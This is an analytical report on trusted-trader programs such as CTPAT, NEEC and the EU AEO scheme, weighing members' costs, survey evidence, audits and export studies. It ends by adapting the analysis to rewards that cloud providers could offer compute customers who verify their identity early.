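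Nikoofal and colleagues applied this to ten of the largest US importers. When inspection capacity was low, the smallest group of members was Walmart, Dole, Chiquita, Samsung and LG. Dole and Chiquita got fewer inspections because delay costs them ten times as much per hour as it costs Walmart. Walmart, the attacker's preferred target, got no inspections, on the reasoning that its own spending and government help would make it secure enough. Samsung and LG joined for the security benefit alone. When the group grew to all ten firms, none of them got fewer inspections.

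The result for the electronics firms is doubtful. The paper bases a firm's potential loss on stock-market data and lists LG's share price as $70,800, which looks like a figure in Korean won. A share price is also a poor guide to what a company could lose, because it depends on how many shares the company has issued.

The model has wider problems as a guide to policy. It assumes the government can set a separate inspection rate for each firm, while CTPAT offers benefits by tier. It also assumes that attackers can see how much each firm has invested in security and will avoid the secure ones. Membership may be public, but a smuggler can't easily tell a well-run member from one that has let its controls lapse. Exempting the most attractive target from inspection would be dangerous if the government had misjudged that firm's security.

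Like Bakshi and Gans, Nikoofal and colleagues found that ample inspection capacity can discourage firms from joining. Both models treat shorter waits as the main operational reward, so the second finding doesn't independently confirm the first. Nikoofal and colleagues also suggest attracting members by covering part of their security costs through training, shared information or subsidies. Shorter waits for non-members would not reduce the value of this help.

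### How strict should the standard be?

A program's security standard affects both sides of the joining condition. Bagchi and Paul (2017), in *Espionage and the Optimal Standard of the Customs-Trade Partnership against Terrorism*, modeled a government that chooses this standard along with its cargo inspections and its spending on intelligence about terrorists. They found that the government would choose the standard that minimizes congestion but spend less on intelligence than the congestion-minimizing amount. They also found that, over some ranges, membership rises as the standard gets stricter.

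In the break-even example, a stricter standard could attract more importers even though it costs more to meet. Suppose it raises the compliance cost from $66,000 to $72,000 but makes members' containers so much safer that customs cuts their inspection rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. The saving rises to $125 per container and the break-even falls from 660 containers to 576, so more importers would join. A still stricter standard might cost $120,000 and end members' inspections entirely. The saving would then be $150 per container and the break-even 800 containers. Any further tightening could only drive firms away, because customs would have no inspections left to remove.

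### Can a firm tell whether joining would pay?

To apply the joining condition, a firm must know both inspection rates, but it can observe only the rate that currently applies to it.

A large importer can learn from comparing its inspections before and after joining. With 660 containers a year, it would expect about 40 inspections as a non-member and 13 as a member. That drop is too big to be luck, though a change of supplier or route could also explain it. An importer with 50 containers a year would expect three inspections before joining and one after. But it could easily have one inspection in a year as a non-member or three as a member, so even after several years it might not know whether membership had made a difference.

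## Which firms join, and what reasons do they give?

Researchers have asked CTPAT members in three large surveys whether the program is worth the cost. About a third said yes in 2007 and about half in 2020, though many members can't measure what they gain. Importers mostly wanted fewer inspections and disruptions, while many trucking companies, manufacturers and brokers joined because their customers expected it.

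### The three surveys

CBP commissioned the first survey from the University of Virginia. *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey* (Diop and Hartman, 2007) reports the results. The university surveyed members again in 2010, and CBP's 2014 brochure *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT)* briefly summarizes the results. Gina, Farrelly and colleagues (2021) published the findings of the third survey, run in 2020, in *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program*. They worked for the consultancy CT Strategies, and the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, funded their work.

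| Survey | Members invited | Replies | Benefits exceed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 6,000 | 1,756 (29%) | 33% |
| 2010 | 8,166 | 3,901 (48%) | About 43% |
| 2020 | 9,907 | 3,279 (33%) | 51% |

The 2010 share is approximate because it is based on a remark by Gina and colleagues that the share was about 10 points higher than in 2007.

All three surveys covered only members, so they can't show why other firms stayed out. People close to the program also shaped the questions. Diop and Hartman based their 2007 questions partly on interviews with 13 firms known to support CTPAT. In 2020, former CTPAT officials helped write the questionnaire, and the program reminded members to complete it. Respondents were anonymous in 2020, which should have made criticism easier. But two-thirds of those invited didn't reply, and firms that found the program useless had little reason to complete a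 70-question survey that took half an hour.

### Do members think it pays?

The rise from 33 to 51 percent overstates how much opinion improved. In 2007 the average respondent had been a member for only 2.6 years, and 26 percent of firms thought it was too early to compare costs and benefits. By 2020 only 8 percent thought so. Among firms with a view, the share saying that benefits exceeded costs rose from 44 to 55 percent, or 11 points instead of 18.

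The mix of respondents also changed between 2007 and 2020. Importers fell from 54 to 37 percent of the sample, while foreign manufacturers, who like the program more, rose from 7 to 23 percent. If the mix had stayed the same, the rise among firms with an opinion would have been only about 7 points.

| Type of member | Benefits exceed costs, 2007 | Benefits exceed costs, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Importers | 36% | 46% |
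| Carriers (highway carriers only in 2020) | 25% | 54% |
| Foreign manufacturers | 36% | 64% |
| Brokers and freight consolidators (and port operators in 2007) | 29% | 34–35% |

Opinion improved most among carriers and foreign manufacturers. Importers, who stand to gain most directly from fewer inspections, were only 10 points more positive than in 2007.

According to CBP, 30 percent of firms that had been members for less than a year reported a net benefit in 2010, compared with 48 percent of those that had been members for more than five years. Gina and colleagues reported in 2020 that satisfaction also rose with length of membership, but their figures don't really support this. The share reporting a net benefit was 45 percent among firms with under three years of membership, 55 percent among those with three to ten years, and 48 percent among those with 11 or more. Nearly a third of the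 newest members were undecided. Without undecided firms, the shares are about 62, 60 and 50 percent, so satisfaction was lowest among the longest-standing members. That is surprising, because dissatisfied firms in that group have had the most time to leave.

Large companies were more positive than small ones in 2010. Among firms with over $10 billion in annual revenue, 56 percent reported a net benefit, compared with 37 percent of firms with under $10 million. The 2020 results don't include a breakdown by size.

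### Members that left

Very few members say they plan to leave. In 2020, only 1 percent of importers and almost no highway carriers expected to. But CTPAT's records show that 642 firms withdrew in 2018 and 593 in 2019, or between 5 and 6 percent of members each year, while only 423 and 349 joined. Importers left especially fast, with 348 withdrawing and 129 joining over the two years.

Some firms withdrew because they had closed or stopped trading across borders, but the survey missed any firm that had already decided to leave because the costs were too high. Of the 429 surveyed members that had considered leaving, 87 percent cited increases in the requirements, cost or workload. Almost one in five importers had considered leaving, compared with 8 percent of highway carriers.

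### Why importers join

Importers' reasons for joining mostly match what CBP offers. In 2020, 80 percent of them rated fewer examinations as very important or the single most important benefit, and 78 percent said the same of each of two others, fewer supply-chain disruptions and front-of-the-line inspection. In 2007, fewer disruptions ranked above a lower inspection rate, with 78 percent rating the former as extremely important and 74 percent the latter. The two reasons overlap, since an unexpected inspection is itself a disruption.

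The surveys are a poor guide to which reason matters most. In the 2020 survey, respondents could apparently choose more than one benefit as the "single most important", because the shares for importers' top seven add up to well over 100 percent. In 2007, Diop and Hartman averaged ratings on a four-point scale but left out firms that didn't consider the item a benefit. Even lower insurance rates, the lowest-rated of the ten benefits they asked all members about, averaged 3.15.

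Some firms joined for reasons other than saving money. In 2007, 60 percent of members rated demonstrating good corporate citizenship as extremely important, and 42 percent said the same of promoting patriotism. Many early members probably meant these answers, because the program began within weeks of the September 11 attacks, though such answers are easy to give. Gina and colleagues think newer members care more about tangible returns. About eight in ten firms that had been members for less than three years tracked the program's benefits, compared with two-thirds of all members.

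### Pressure from customers

For many other members, the main reward comes from their customers. Trucking companies and brokers can't earn a lower risk score by joining, because CBP's software can apply that benefit only to importers and exporters. Yet in 2020, 40 percent of highway carriers thought they could lose at least half their business if they left CTPAT.

The 2020 survey also produced the widely quoted figure that 56 percent of members would lose at least 10 percent of their business if they left. The figure excludes the quarter of respondents who weren't sure, so about 42 percent of all respondents expected a loss that large. Among firms that gave an estimate, the share was 79 percent for highway carriers and 62 percent for foreign manufacturers. Importers were the least likely to expect a large loss.

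The pressure to join starts with large importers. CTPAT requires members to look into the security of their business partners, and an importer can save itself work by asking those partners to get certified. An importer also needs a member carrier to get its goods into the FAST lanes. Gina and colleagues trace most of the contract terms requiring membership to the car industry, where factories hold little stock and a late truck can be expensive. A carrier that refuses to join can lose the contract, but the importer can usually find another carrier.

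CBP wanted importers to put pressure on their suppliers. The program began with seven importers, and CBP describes using corporate influence to reach "beyond the regulatory reach of the U.S. government". CBP has little power to make a foreign factory lock its gates or screen its staff, but the factory's largest customer may be able to insist.

The requirement was already common in 2007, when 63 percent of members other than importers had customers that required certification, including 72 percent of carriers and 36 percent of foreign manufacturers. The report's summary calls this the principal reason these members joined, but the detailed results show only that the requirement existed. A few customers could be enough to lead a firm to join. The average carrier had 685 customers, of which only 35 were CTPAT members.

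A firm facing this pressure compares its compliance cost with the profit it would lose by staying out. Suppose a trucking company has $5 million in annual revenue and would lose a tenth of it by staying out. If it makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar, it would lose $50,000 in profit a year. In 2007, CTPAT members with less than $10 million in revenue that gave estimates had spent an average of about $17,000 on physical security and $10,000 on staff to meet the program's criteria. At those costs, the company should join even if customs gives it nothing in return.

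Most firms that join for this reason are protecting sales they already have. In 2007, members other than importers rated keeping existing customers above winning new ones, and rated increasing sales last. Only 17 percent had gained customers through membership, while 69 percent had seen no change. We would expect this if most of a carrier's competitors had also joined, because certification would no longer set the carrier apart, even though customers would still rule out a carrier that lacked it.

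Customer pressure, unlike priority in the inspection queue, can grow stronger as more carriers join the program. A buyer can then insist on certification without giving up much choice, which makes it harder for the remaining carriers to stay out.

The weakness of customer pressure is that the firms it brings in need the certificate more than they need better security. One respondent in 2020 saw "No real benefit or reason to join other than required by some shippers". A carrier whose customers don't care about certification won't feel this pressure, however poor its security. The pressure can also be hard on small carriers. Some have a single truck and one or two contracts, and Gina and colleagues report that losing certification after a security breach can put them out of business.

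### What joining costs

CTPAT charges no fee, so the cost is whatever a firm spends to meet the security criteria and show that it does. In 2007, the most common expense was physical security, such as fences, cameras and locks. About 57 percent of members had spent money on it, and those that gave a figure had spent an average of $38,471. Nearly half of importers had paid to set up security reviews of their suppliers or to teach suppliers about the requirements, at an average of more than $13,000 for each.

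The break-even example used a compliance cost of $66,000 a year, close to importers' average spending on supply chain security in 2005. That probably overstates what CTPAT added, because importers had already spent an average of $35,000 in the year before they joined. A few big spenders also pulled the averages up. Median spending was $2,000 before joining and $10,000 in 2005. An importer whose costs rose by $8,000 would break even at 80 containers a year instead of 660.

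Many members had little left to do when they joined. The share that had already met most or nearly all of the criteria was 50 percent in 2007 and 53 percent in 2020. Gina and colleagues conclude that in most cases membership doesn't add much to what a company would spend on security anyway. That may be true of members, but firms that would have to start from scratch have more reason to stay out, and the survey didn't reach them. The program may therefore look cheap partly because it attracts firms that need to spend little to qualify.

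### Why large firms join more often

Larger members spent more to meet the criteria, but nowhere near in proportion to their size. For each item, the table shows average costs in 2007 among firms that had spent money on it and gave an estimate.

| Annual revenue | Physical security | Staff to run CTPAT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | $16,739 | $9,808 | $2,628 |
| $10 million to $100 million | $23,160 | $24,220 | $4,200 |
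| $100 million to $10 billion | $43,718 | $39,523 | $12,778 |
| $10 billion or more | $98,673 | $67,317 | $20,588 |

Firms in the top revenue group had at least 1,000 times the revenue of those in the bottom group but spent only six to eight times as much. Physical security cost the smallest firms at least 0.17 percent of a year's revenue on average, and the largest at most 0.001 percent. The real gap may be narrower, because some firms in the top group were probably subsidiaries reporting a parent company's revenue. Nearly a fifth of the firms that gave a figure for physical security placed themselves in that group, which seems too many.

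Costs in Latin America also vary widely. Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus (2016), in *Trust No One?*, cite an Inter-American Development Bank survey of about 140 certified firms in the region. Getting certified cost them from less than $5,000 to more than $1 million, with a median of $22,500. Staying certified cost between $2,000 and $100,000, with a median of $10,000.

Carballo and colleagues compare certification to buying new production technology. A firm pays a fixed cost up front and then pays less on every shipment, so firms that ship more have more reason to join. A firm with the median costs that spread the initial $22,500 over five years would pay $14,500 a year in total. That is 2.9 percent of sales for a company exporting $500,000 of goods a year, but 0.004 percent for one exporting $334 million, which even a tiny saving per shipment would cover.

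### Mexico's certified firms

The average member of Mexico's AEO program, which goes by its Spanish initials, NEEC, exported $334 million in 2014, compared with about $11 million for the average Mexican exporter. The average member also sold 89 products in eight or nine countries, while the average exporter sold 11 products in two or three. Mexico certified its first firm in March 2012 and had more than 400 members by 2014. They made up 1.4 percent of the country's exporters but accounted for over 40 percent of its exports.

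Because of this lopsidedness, customs officials can cover a large share of trade by vetting a few hundred companies, much as CTPAT does with imports to the United States. But about 98.6 percent of exporters remain outside the program, and most of them are small.

Fixed costs are only part of the explanation. NEEC charges a fee of about $1,650, which would hardly deter a serious exporter, but it also requires a three-year trading record, so new firms can't join. Almost all its members came from an older program with much stricter size limits.

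Mexico had launched that program, Compañía Certificada (CC), in 2002. It offered fewer inspections and faster clearance but had no security requirements. A firm could generally qualify if it had imported more than 300 million pesos (about $20 million) in goods in the previous six months. The threshold was about $13 million for firms that import materials temporarily to make goods for export, and customs could approve some of these firms below that threshold. Courier companies were also eligible.

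About 97 percent of NEEC members had previously belonged to CC. These firms already had some of the benefits and a record with customs, so they could upgrade more easily than an outsider could join. Carballo and colleagues suspect that fast-growing firms with good export prospects were more likely to apply, which makes it harder to tell how much membership itself raised exports.

The 97 percent was a mixed result for customs. It now had evidence that CC had never required about the physical security, staff and business partners of several hundred major traders. But only about a dozen of the roughly 400 members were new to its trusted programs.

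## Do members receive the benefits they were promised?

In 2017, more than 15 years after CTPAT began, CBP could not show that members' cargo got easier treatment than anyone else's. It has since corrected some of its records and now estimates what importers save on examinations. The saving is small compared with what many of them spend on compliance. The strongest study of a trusted program, from Mexico, found slightly fewer inspections, slightly faster clearance and a very large rise in exports. Easier customs treatment can explain only a small part of that rise.

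### The 2017 audit

According to CBP's 2014 guide to CTPAT's benefits, Tier 2 members were about 3.5 times less likely than non-members to face a security examination, and Tier 3 members were nine times less likely. If CBP inspected 6 percent of non-members' containers, as in the break-even example, it would inspect about 1.7 percent of Tier 2 members' containers and 0.7 percent of Tier 3 members'.

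GAO tried to check such claims against CBP's own data from the Dashboard, a tool CBP had used since 2012 to compare members with non-members on examinations, holds and processing times. GAO looked at fiscal years 2011 through 2015, with separate figures for air, truck, ship and rail. Members' shipments did not consistently do better on any of the three measures, and Tier 2 members did not consistently do better than Tier 1. The results surprised CTPAT's director and staff, who then checked the Dashboard and found apparent errors in its data or formulas, including one in the number of examinations on the southwest border in 2015.

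GAO judged the data too unreliable to show whether members had received the benefits, so CBP couldn't be sure that they had, even though it was advertising precise figures. CBP staff had never finished testing the Dashboard and did not regularly review the data in it.

CBP kept no data on CTPAT's other benefits. Some, such as access to a security specialist, are hard to measure, but others look easier. For example, if CBP picks one container to examine from a shipment of ten, the "stratified exam" benefit lets an eligible importer take the other nine, still sealed, to its own premises during the examination. A non-member would have to leave those nine at the port. CBP could presumably record how often importers use this benefit and how many days it saves them.

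### What has CBP corrected?

Repairing the Dashboard took two years. According to GAO, CBP produced new examination rates by tier and mode of transport in July 2017, then had trouble importing data from an older system. CBP also found members whose accounts showed the wrong status. A government shutdown delayed the corrections to these accounts, which staff finished in March 2019. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.

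When a member's status was wrong, CBP might have counted its shipments as a non-member's, which would make any comparison between the groups less accurate. If the targeting software used the same status, some members might also have missed out on their lower risk scores.

GAO closed the recommendation because CBP had repaired its records, not because it had found that members were inspected less. GAO's 2026 audit covered security incidents, enforcement and CBP's legal duties, and didn't examine whether they were. GAO did find similar weaknesses in other CTPAT records. Of 166 records of suspensions and removals, 99 lacked at least one entry.

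### How much is $46 million per importer?

CTPAT importers saved $46 million through reduced examinations in fiscal year 2023, according to CBP's *Accountability and transparency features in the United States’ Customs Trade Partnership* (2024). They saved $47.3 million the following year, according to *CBP Publishes CTPAT 2024 Annual Report* by the logistics company Expeditors.

GAO's audits give the number of importers for other years, about 4,250 in September 2016 and 3,300 in August 2025. Dividing $46 million by these counts gives an average saving of $10,800 to $13,900 per importer.

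The fairest comparison for the examination savings is the extra amount that importers spent after joining. In the 2007 survey, their average annual spending on supply chain security had risen by about $31,000 by 2005. The savings would cover 35 to 45 percent of that increase, and less after adjusting for inflation since 2005. Importers also seem to have kept spending after 2005. FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI* reports an average of $67,811 for 2007, based on early results from the same survey.

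The typical importer may not come out ahead, even though median spending rose by only $8,000. Importers with thousands of containers probably account for much of the $46 million, in which case the typical member saves less than the average.

The $46 million total also implies few avoided inspections. At the $2,500 per inspection assumed in the break-even example, it corresponds to 18,400 inspections, or four to six per importer. The importer in that example had to avoid 26 inspections to break even.

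CBP's article gives the total but not the method. CBP has to assume how often it would have inspected members' cargo if they had not joined. If it used the average rate for non-members, the total overstates CTPAT's effect, because many large, established importers would have avoided some of those inspections anyway. But the total also leaves out shorter queues, priority after disruptions and business from customers that require certification.

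A University of Houston project that cited the 2017 audit was meant to produce a way to calculate members' savings, but in 2024 CBP was still working on a return-on-investment figure for importers.

### How the Mexican study worked

To isolate the effect of membership, a researcher needs to know how the same cargo would have fared without it. Carballo and colleagues came closest to this in their study of NEEC, Mexico's AEO program. The customs agency gave them data on every Mexican export and import transaction, including the firm, product, country, value and weight, whether customs inspected the shipment, and when it received the request and released the goods. The researchers also knew whether the firm was certified at the time. Their main analysis covers 2009 to 2014, roughly three years on either side of NEEC's launch.

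The study groups the transactions into flows, each covering one firm's exports of one product to one country, such as a company's sales of brake pads to Chile. The main estimate uses 265,080 year-to-year changes in these flows, all from firms in NEEC or in CC, the older program from which most NEEC members came. CC firms already had fewer inspections and faster clearance, so the study mostly measures the gain from moving to a better program rather than from joining one for the first time.

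Firms could be certified in any month. A firm certified in June might therefore have some flows that it shipped only before June and others that it also shipped afterwards. Carballo and colleagues compared flows like these within the same firm and year, using the equation

Δ ln *X* = *α* × Δ*NEEC* + firm-year effect + product-country-year effect + error

*X* is the value of a flow in a given year. *NEEC* equals 1 if the firm made any of that flow's shipments while certified, and 0 otherwise. The firm-year effect removes anything that changed all of a firm's exports in that year, such as a new manager or factory. The product-country-year effect removes changes in demand, such as a boom in Chilean car repairs. *α* is the estimated effect of certification after these changes are removed.

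### Inspections and clearance times

Certification reduced inspections of exports by 2.6 percentage points and clearance time by about 2.6 percent. If clearance normally took 24 hours, the saving would be 37 minutes. The clearance result is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. For imports, inspections fell by 1.1 percentage points and clearance time by 1 percent. Carballo and colleagues also found that exports rose by about as much at customs offices without express lanes as at those with them.

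The inspection figure is less reliable than it looks because the study counts a flow as inspected only if every customs declaration in that year included an inspected shipment. If customs inspects one declaration in ten at random, a flow with one declaration has a 10 percent chance of counting as inspected, but a flow with two has a 1 percent chance. Certified flows had more shipments, so they would tend to be counted as inspected less often even if customs treated them no differently.

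Mexican customs may have gained a little too. Carballo and colleagues estimate that NEEC saved about $520,000 a year in inspectors' pay and cost $422,000 in staff time to certify firms.

### Did exports rise by 73 percent?

The main estimate of *α* for exports is 0.549. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means certification raised a flow's exports by about 73 percent.

Carballo and colleagues describe the result differently, writing that certification brought "73.1% higher export growth." They apply this to the average growth rate of 3.8 percent, which gives an increase of 2.8 percentage points. On their reading, a $1 million export flow that would otherwise have grown to $1.04 million would reach about $1.07 million. If certification instead raised the level of exports by 73.1 percent, the same flow would reach about $1.8 million.

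The first reading follows from the equation. The paper also uses it elsewhere to convert a coefficient of 0.383 into a 46.7 percent increase in the number of shipments. The 2.8-point figure therefore appears to be a mistake, and the effect the study claims is much larger.

The estimated effect of certification on exports is also hard to explain by easier customs treatment. Carballo and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent cut in clearance time goes with about 0.43 percent more exports, so a 2.6 percent cut would raise exports by only 1.1 percent. When they controlled for clearance time in the main equation, the estimated effect of certification barely changed.

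They suggest that certification also signals reliability to foreign buyers. They point to larger effects in distant countries and in countries with their own AEO programs, where buyers should know what the certificate means. But these estimates are too imprecise to show that the differences are real. A signal would also have to work very fast to raise sales this much within a year or so.

### Checks for self-selection

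The comparison within each firm and year deals with the risk that fast-growing companies were keener to join, but a firm might still have joined for the sake of one promising market. Carballo and colleagues ran several checks:

- **Earlier dates.** They pretended that flows had become certified one or two years before they really did. The false dates gave effects of 15 and 17 percent, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The true dates gave 100 and 82 percent for the same flows.
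- **Firms certified at similar times.** They compared firms certified within about a year of each other, since firms about to join should resemble those that just had. The estimate for 2013 and 2014 was 93 percent. The one for 2012 and 2013 is probably a misprint, because its standard error is twice the size of the estimate, yet the paper marks it as highly significant.
- **Minor markets.** A firm is unlikely to seek certification for the sake of a country where it sells little. Effects in less important markets were still between 55 and 82 percent.
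- **Other programs.** More than half of NEEC firms also belonged to CTPAT. The effect was smaller for those that didn't, but still 46 percent.

They also looked for signs that certified firms had simply taken sales from other Mexican exporters, and found none.

### A problem the checks don't catch

The study's definition of a certified flow probably exaggerates the effect. Suppose a firm becomes certified at the end of March, and its only Chilean customer stopped ordering in February. The Chilean flow has no shipments after March, so it counts as uncertified, and its exports for the year fall sharply. The firm's flows that continue past March count as certified. Certified flows would therefore appear to do much better even if certification had no effect. If the Chilean customer returned the next year, the flow would count as newly certified just as its sales recovered.

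Moving the certification date back a year can't detect this distortion, because it arises in the year a flow's status changes. Carballo and colleagues also found that the effect was largest for flows first shipped under certification early in the year, and took this as a sign that certification was working. The distortion would produce the same pattern, since a flow that stops in February loses more of its annual sales than one that stops in October.

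Estimates from other versions of the equation support this concern. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's coefficients in the same way as the 73 percent figure.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Estimated rise in exports |
|---|---|
| Firm-year and product-country-year effects (main estimate) | 73% |
| The same, giving larger flows more weight | 44% |
| Product-country-year effects only | 22% |
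| No such effects | 14% |
| Half-yearly data, comparing periods within the same flow and year | 15% |

The estimate is largest when it comes from comparing flows within one firm and year, where the distortion should be worst. The lower figures are more believable, but they also have weaknesses. The two lowest, 14 and 15 percent, are no larger than the effects the false dates produced. NEEC may well have helped its members export more, but the study can't show by how much.

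### Uneven treatment in Europe

More recent evidence from the EU shows that members can miss out on promised benefits. The European Court of Auditors (2023) looked at Belgium, Denmark, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands between 2019 and 2022 to check whether countries were running the AEO program properly. It found that some countries gave benefits only to AEOs with particular roles in the supply chain, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*.

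The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023) reported that AEOs handle about three-quarters of EU imports and more than 80 percent of exports. Uneven treatment of AEOs therefore affects a lot of trade. Priority over non-members is also less valuable when members handle most of the trade.

### How could a program prove its rewards?

A firm that doubts it will receive a reward will value that reward less. In the break-even example, an importer with 1,000 containers a year would save $100,000 on inspections and spend $66,000 on compliance, so it should join. If it thought there was only an even chance that the lower inspection rate was real, it would expect to save $50,000 and would stay out. The break-even point would double from 660 containers to 1,320.

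Doubt about the benefits also affects who joins. Firms that need a certificate for their customers will apply even if they doubt they'll be inspected less, while firms that would join only for fewer inspections will hesitate. If members can't see a benefit, they won't notice when it shrinks, so the agency is under little pressure to maintain it.

Members can see some benefits for themselves. A driver in a dedicated border lane, for example, can see the queue in the regular lanes. In the early results of the 2007 survey that FreightWaves reported, 42 percent of motor carriers said that their waits at the border had fallen.

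To show that members receive a less visible benefit, an agency needs to record how it treated each shipment and the firm's status on the day the shipment arrived. It should also log why it chose a shipment for examination, how long the shipment waited and what the examination cost the importer. When it compares members with non-members, the agency needs to account for differences in their size, goods and past compliance, because these could explain a gap in their inspection rates.

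CBP may be able to avoid much of this difficulty. Its software could score members' shipments a second time without the reduction for membership, and record which ones CBP would then have selected for examination. This would directly estimate how many examinations each member avoided. To measure the effect on waiting times, CBP could start newly approved members' benefits at randomly chosen dates a few months apart, and compare waiting times for members whose benefits had started with those for members whose benefits had not.

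CBP could then send each importer a yearly statement of how many containers it imported, how many were examined and how many examinations membership prevented. It could also publish the averages by firm size, so that an importer with 200 containers could judge the benefit of joining before paying for new fences and cameras.

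## What could cloud providers offer customers who verify early?

A cloud provider could offer customers who verify early quicker approval of large orders, larger quotas, priority for scarce chips, smaller prepayments, fewer mistaken suspensions, and a verification that other providers accept. Each resembles something that customs agencies offer, but a cloud customer, unlike an importer, can switch to another provider.

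| Reward | Nearest customs benefit | Main cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approval | Simplified declarations | Checking some customers that never place a large order |
| Larger quota | Self-release by Trust and Check traders | More exposure to fraud and unpaid bills |
| Priority for scarce chips | Front-of-the-line inspection | Delay for other paying customers |
| Smaller prepayment | Reduced guarantee | Less protection if the customer doesn't pay |
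| Fewer automated suspensions | Fewer examinations | Slower response to a stolen or abusive account |
| One verification for several providers | Recognition of foreign AEOs | Customers can leave more easily |

### What is a shorter wait worth?

Suppose that waiting for chips costs a start-up $20,000 a day, mostly in salaries for engineers who can't start work, and that verification costs it $15,000 in staff time and legal fees. If verification cuts the wait from ten days to three, it saves the start-up $140,000, so the start-up should join. If the ordinary wait falls to three and a half days, verification saves only $10,000, which is less than it costs, so the start-up should not join. It breaks even when verification saves three-quarters of a day. The same joining condition applies to importers, except that they save inspections instead of days of waiting.

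The benefit also depends on the number of orders. If early verification saves half a day per order, a start-up that places two large orders a year gains $20,000, enough to cover the cost. A start-up with only a 50% chance of passing the checks would need to save a day and a half on a single order.

Verification speeds up only the provider's review of the customer. If the customer spends nine of the ten days waiting for hardware, verification can save one day at most, worth $20,000. To save a week, the provider would usually also have to move the customer up the queue for chips, which helps only while there is a queue.

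### How scarce is compute in late 2026?

The largest cloud providers were still short of capacity at the end of October. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, compares the third-quarter results of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have about 61 percent of the cloud market. Each had more than $560 billion in unfulfilled signed contracts, although Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial business. All three said they could not add capacity as fast as customers signed up for it. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood: "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

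Those contracts don't show how long a new customer would wait. Amazon's have an average of 6.1 years left, so much of that backlog is for computing that customers won't use for years.

Rental prices are a better guide, and they have moved both ways this year. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rents for Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU (graphics processing unit, the main type of AI chip), had risen 40 percent. The investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had climbed from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud provider, had raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three.

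More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One of those start-ups earns tens of millions of dollars a month, according to a summary of the report (Faisal, 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*), so they aren't all failing companies.

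These accounts are compatible. A customer that wants thousands of linked chips from a major provider probably still has to wait, while one that needs a few hundred may find a reseller eager to sell to it. Priority is therefore worth most to the largest customers, whom an authority would also most like to identify. But a reward that depends on a shortage could lose most of its value within months, a risk that customs programs don't face because the border is there every year.

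### Faster approval and larger quotas

Higher quotas are the easiest reward to offer, because providers already cap how many chips a new account can use and decide case by case whether to raise the cap. A provider could approve a verified customer in advance for, say, 500 chips for a stated purpose. The customer could then order up to that number without another review. However, a larger quota wouldn't reserve any chips for the customer.

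This reward would suit new companies best, because they lack the years of paid bills that an established customer can point to. OpenAI's treatment of its customers in 2025 shows how a payment record and an identity check can substitute for each other. OpenAI sorts developers into five usage tiers, which rise with spending. When it introduced identity checks, unverified developers in the lowest three tiers could not use two new models, o3 and o4-mini, according to a user's summary in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a discussion on the company's developer forum. Those in the top two tiers could use the models but lost some features.

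A cloud provider could apply the same idea to chips by accepting a thorough identity check in place of a payment record. Mexico's AEO program, by contrast, excludes firms without a three-year trading record. The cloud provider would risk not being paid, because an identity check doesn't show whether a customer will pay.

Advance approval also mostly reschedules the provider's work rather than removing it. Staff still have to read the ownership documents, including those of some customers who will never place a large order. But they can do this at a quiet time, and one check can cover many orders.

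### Priority for scarce chips

Front-of-the-line inspection costs customs almost nothing, but a cloud provider that moves one customer forward delays another who is also paying and may leave.

The provider also gives up the chance to sell that place in the queue. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents blocks of H100s for fixed periods at $5.97 per chip per hour, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At that price, 512 chips for 30 days cost about $2.2 million. If another customer would pay 20 percent more, holding the chips for a verified customer costs the provider about $440,000. That is far more than the start-up in the example gains from a shorter wait, so the provider would do better to sell to the higher bidder.

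CoreWeave responded to the shortage by asking for more money and longer commitments, and a provider in that position seems to have little reason to give priority away. It would cost less to use verification only as a tiebreaker between customers that offer the same price and contract length. A provider could also reserve a small share of new capacity for verified customers.

Priority can also fail by driving unverified customers away from cloud providers. Some start-ups that lease cloud capacity and resell it are now buying their own chips because they can't get enough capacity, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. If a program pushed unverified customers too far back in the queue, those that could afford chips might buy their own too, and then no provider would check them.

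### Smaller prepayments and shorter contracts

AWS customers pay for those blocks of H100s in advance. A customer with a 10 percent annual cost of capital would save about $18,000 on the $2.2 million order if it could pay at the end of the 30 days instead. That would cover the $15,000 cost of verification even if the customer's wait were no shorter.

Checking a customer's identity doesn't establish that it can pay. A provider would presumably also want evidence of solvency, such as accounts and bank balances, as the EU does before it reduces a guarantee. Many start-ups would struggle to show that they are solvent, including some of those that would find it hardest to pay $2.2 million in advance.

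A verified customer might value a shorter contract even more. The start-ups now trying to rent out spare servers signed long contracts to secure chips during the shortage, and they keep paying when the machines are idle between training runs. A provider that let verified customers commit for one year instead of three would take on the risk that rents will be lower when the year ends. Rents are now falling, so providers would be less willing to take that risk.

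### Fewer mistaken suspensions

Cloud providers use automated systems to catch stolen payment cards and hijacked accounts. A new customer that suddenly starts using hundreds of expensive chips can look much like a thief. If a provider wrongly suspended the start-up's account during its 30-day block, the 512 prepaid chips would sit idle, wasting about $73,000 a day.

A provider could give a verified customer's account a lower risk score, as a CTPAT importer's container gets. But a verified account is more attractive to steal, and if the provider hesitates to suspend it, the thief has more time to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI companies with the most developed verification programs, both require stronger login security in return for easier treatment.

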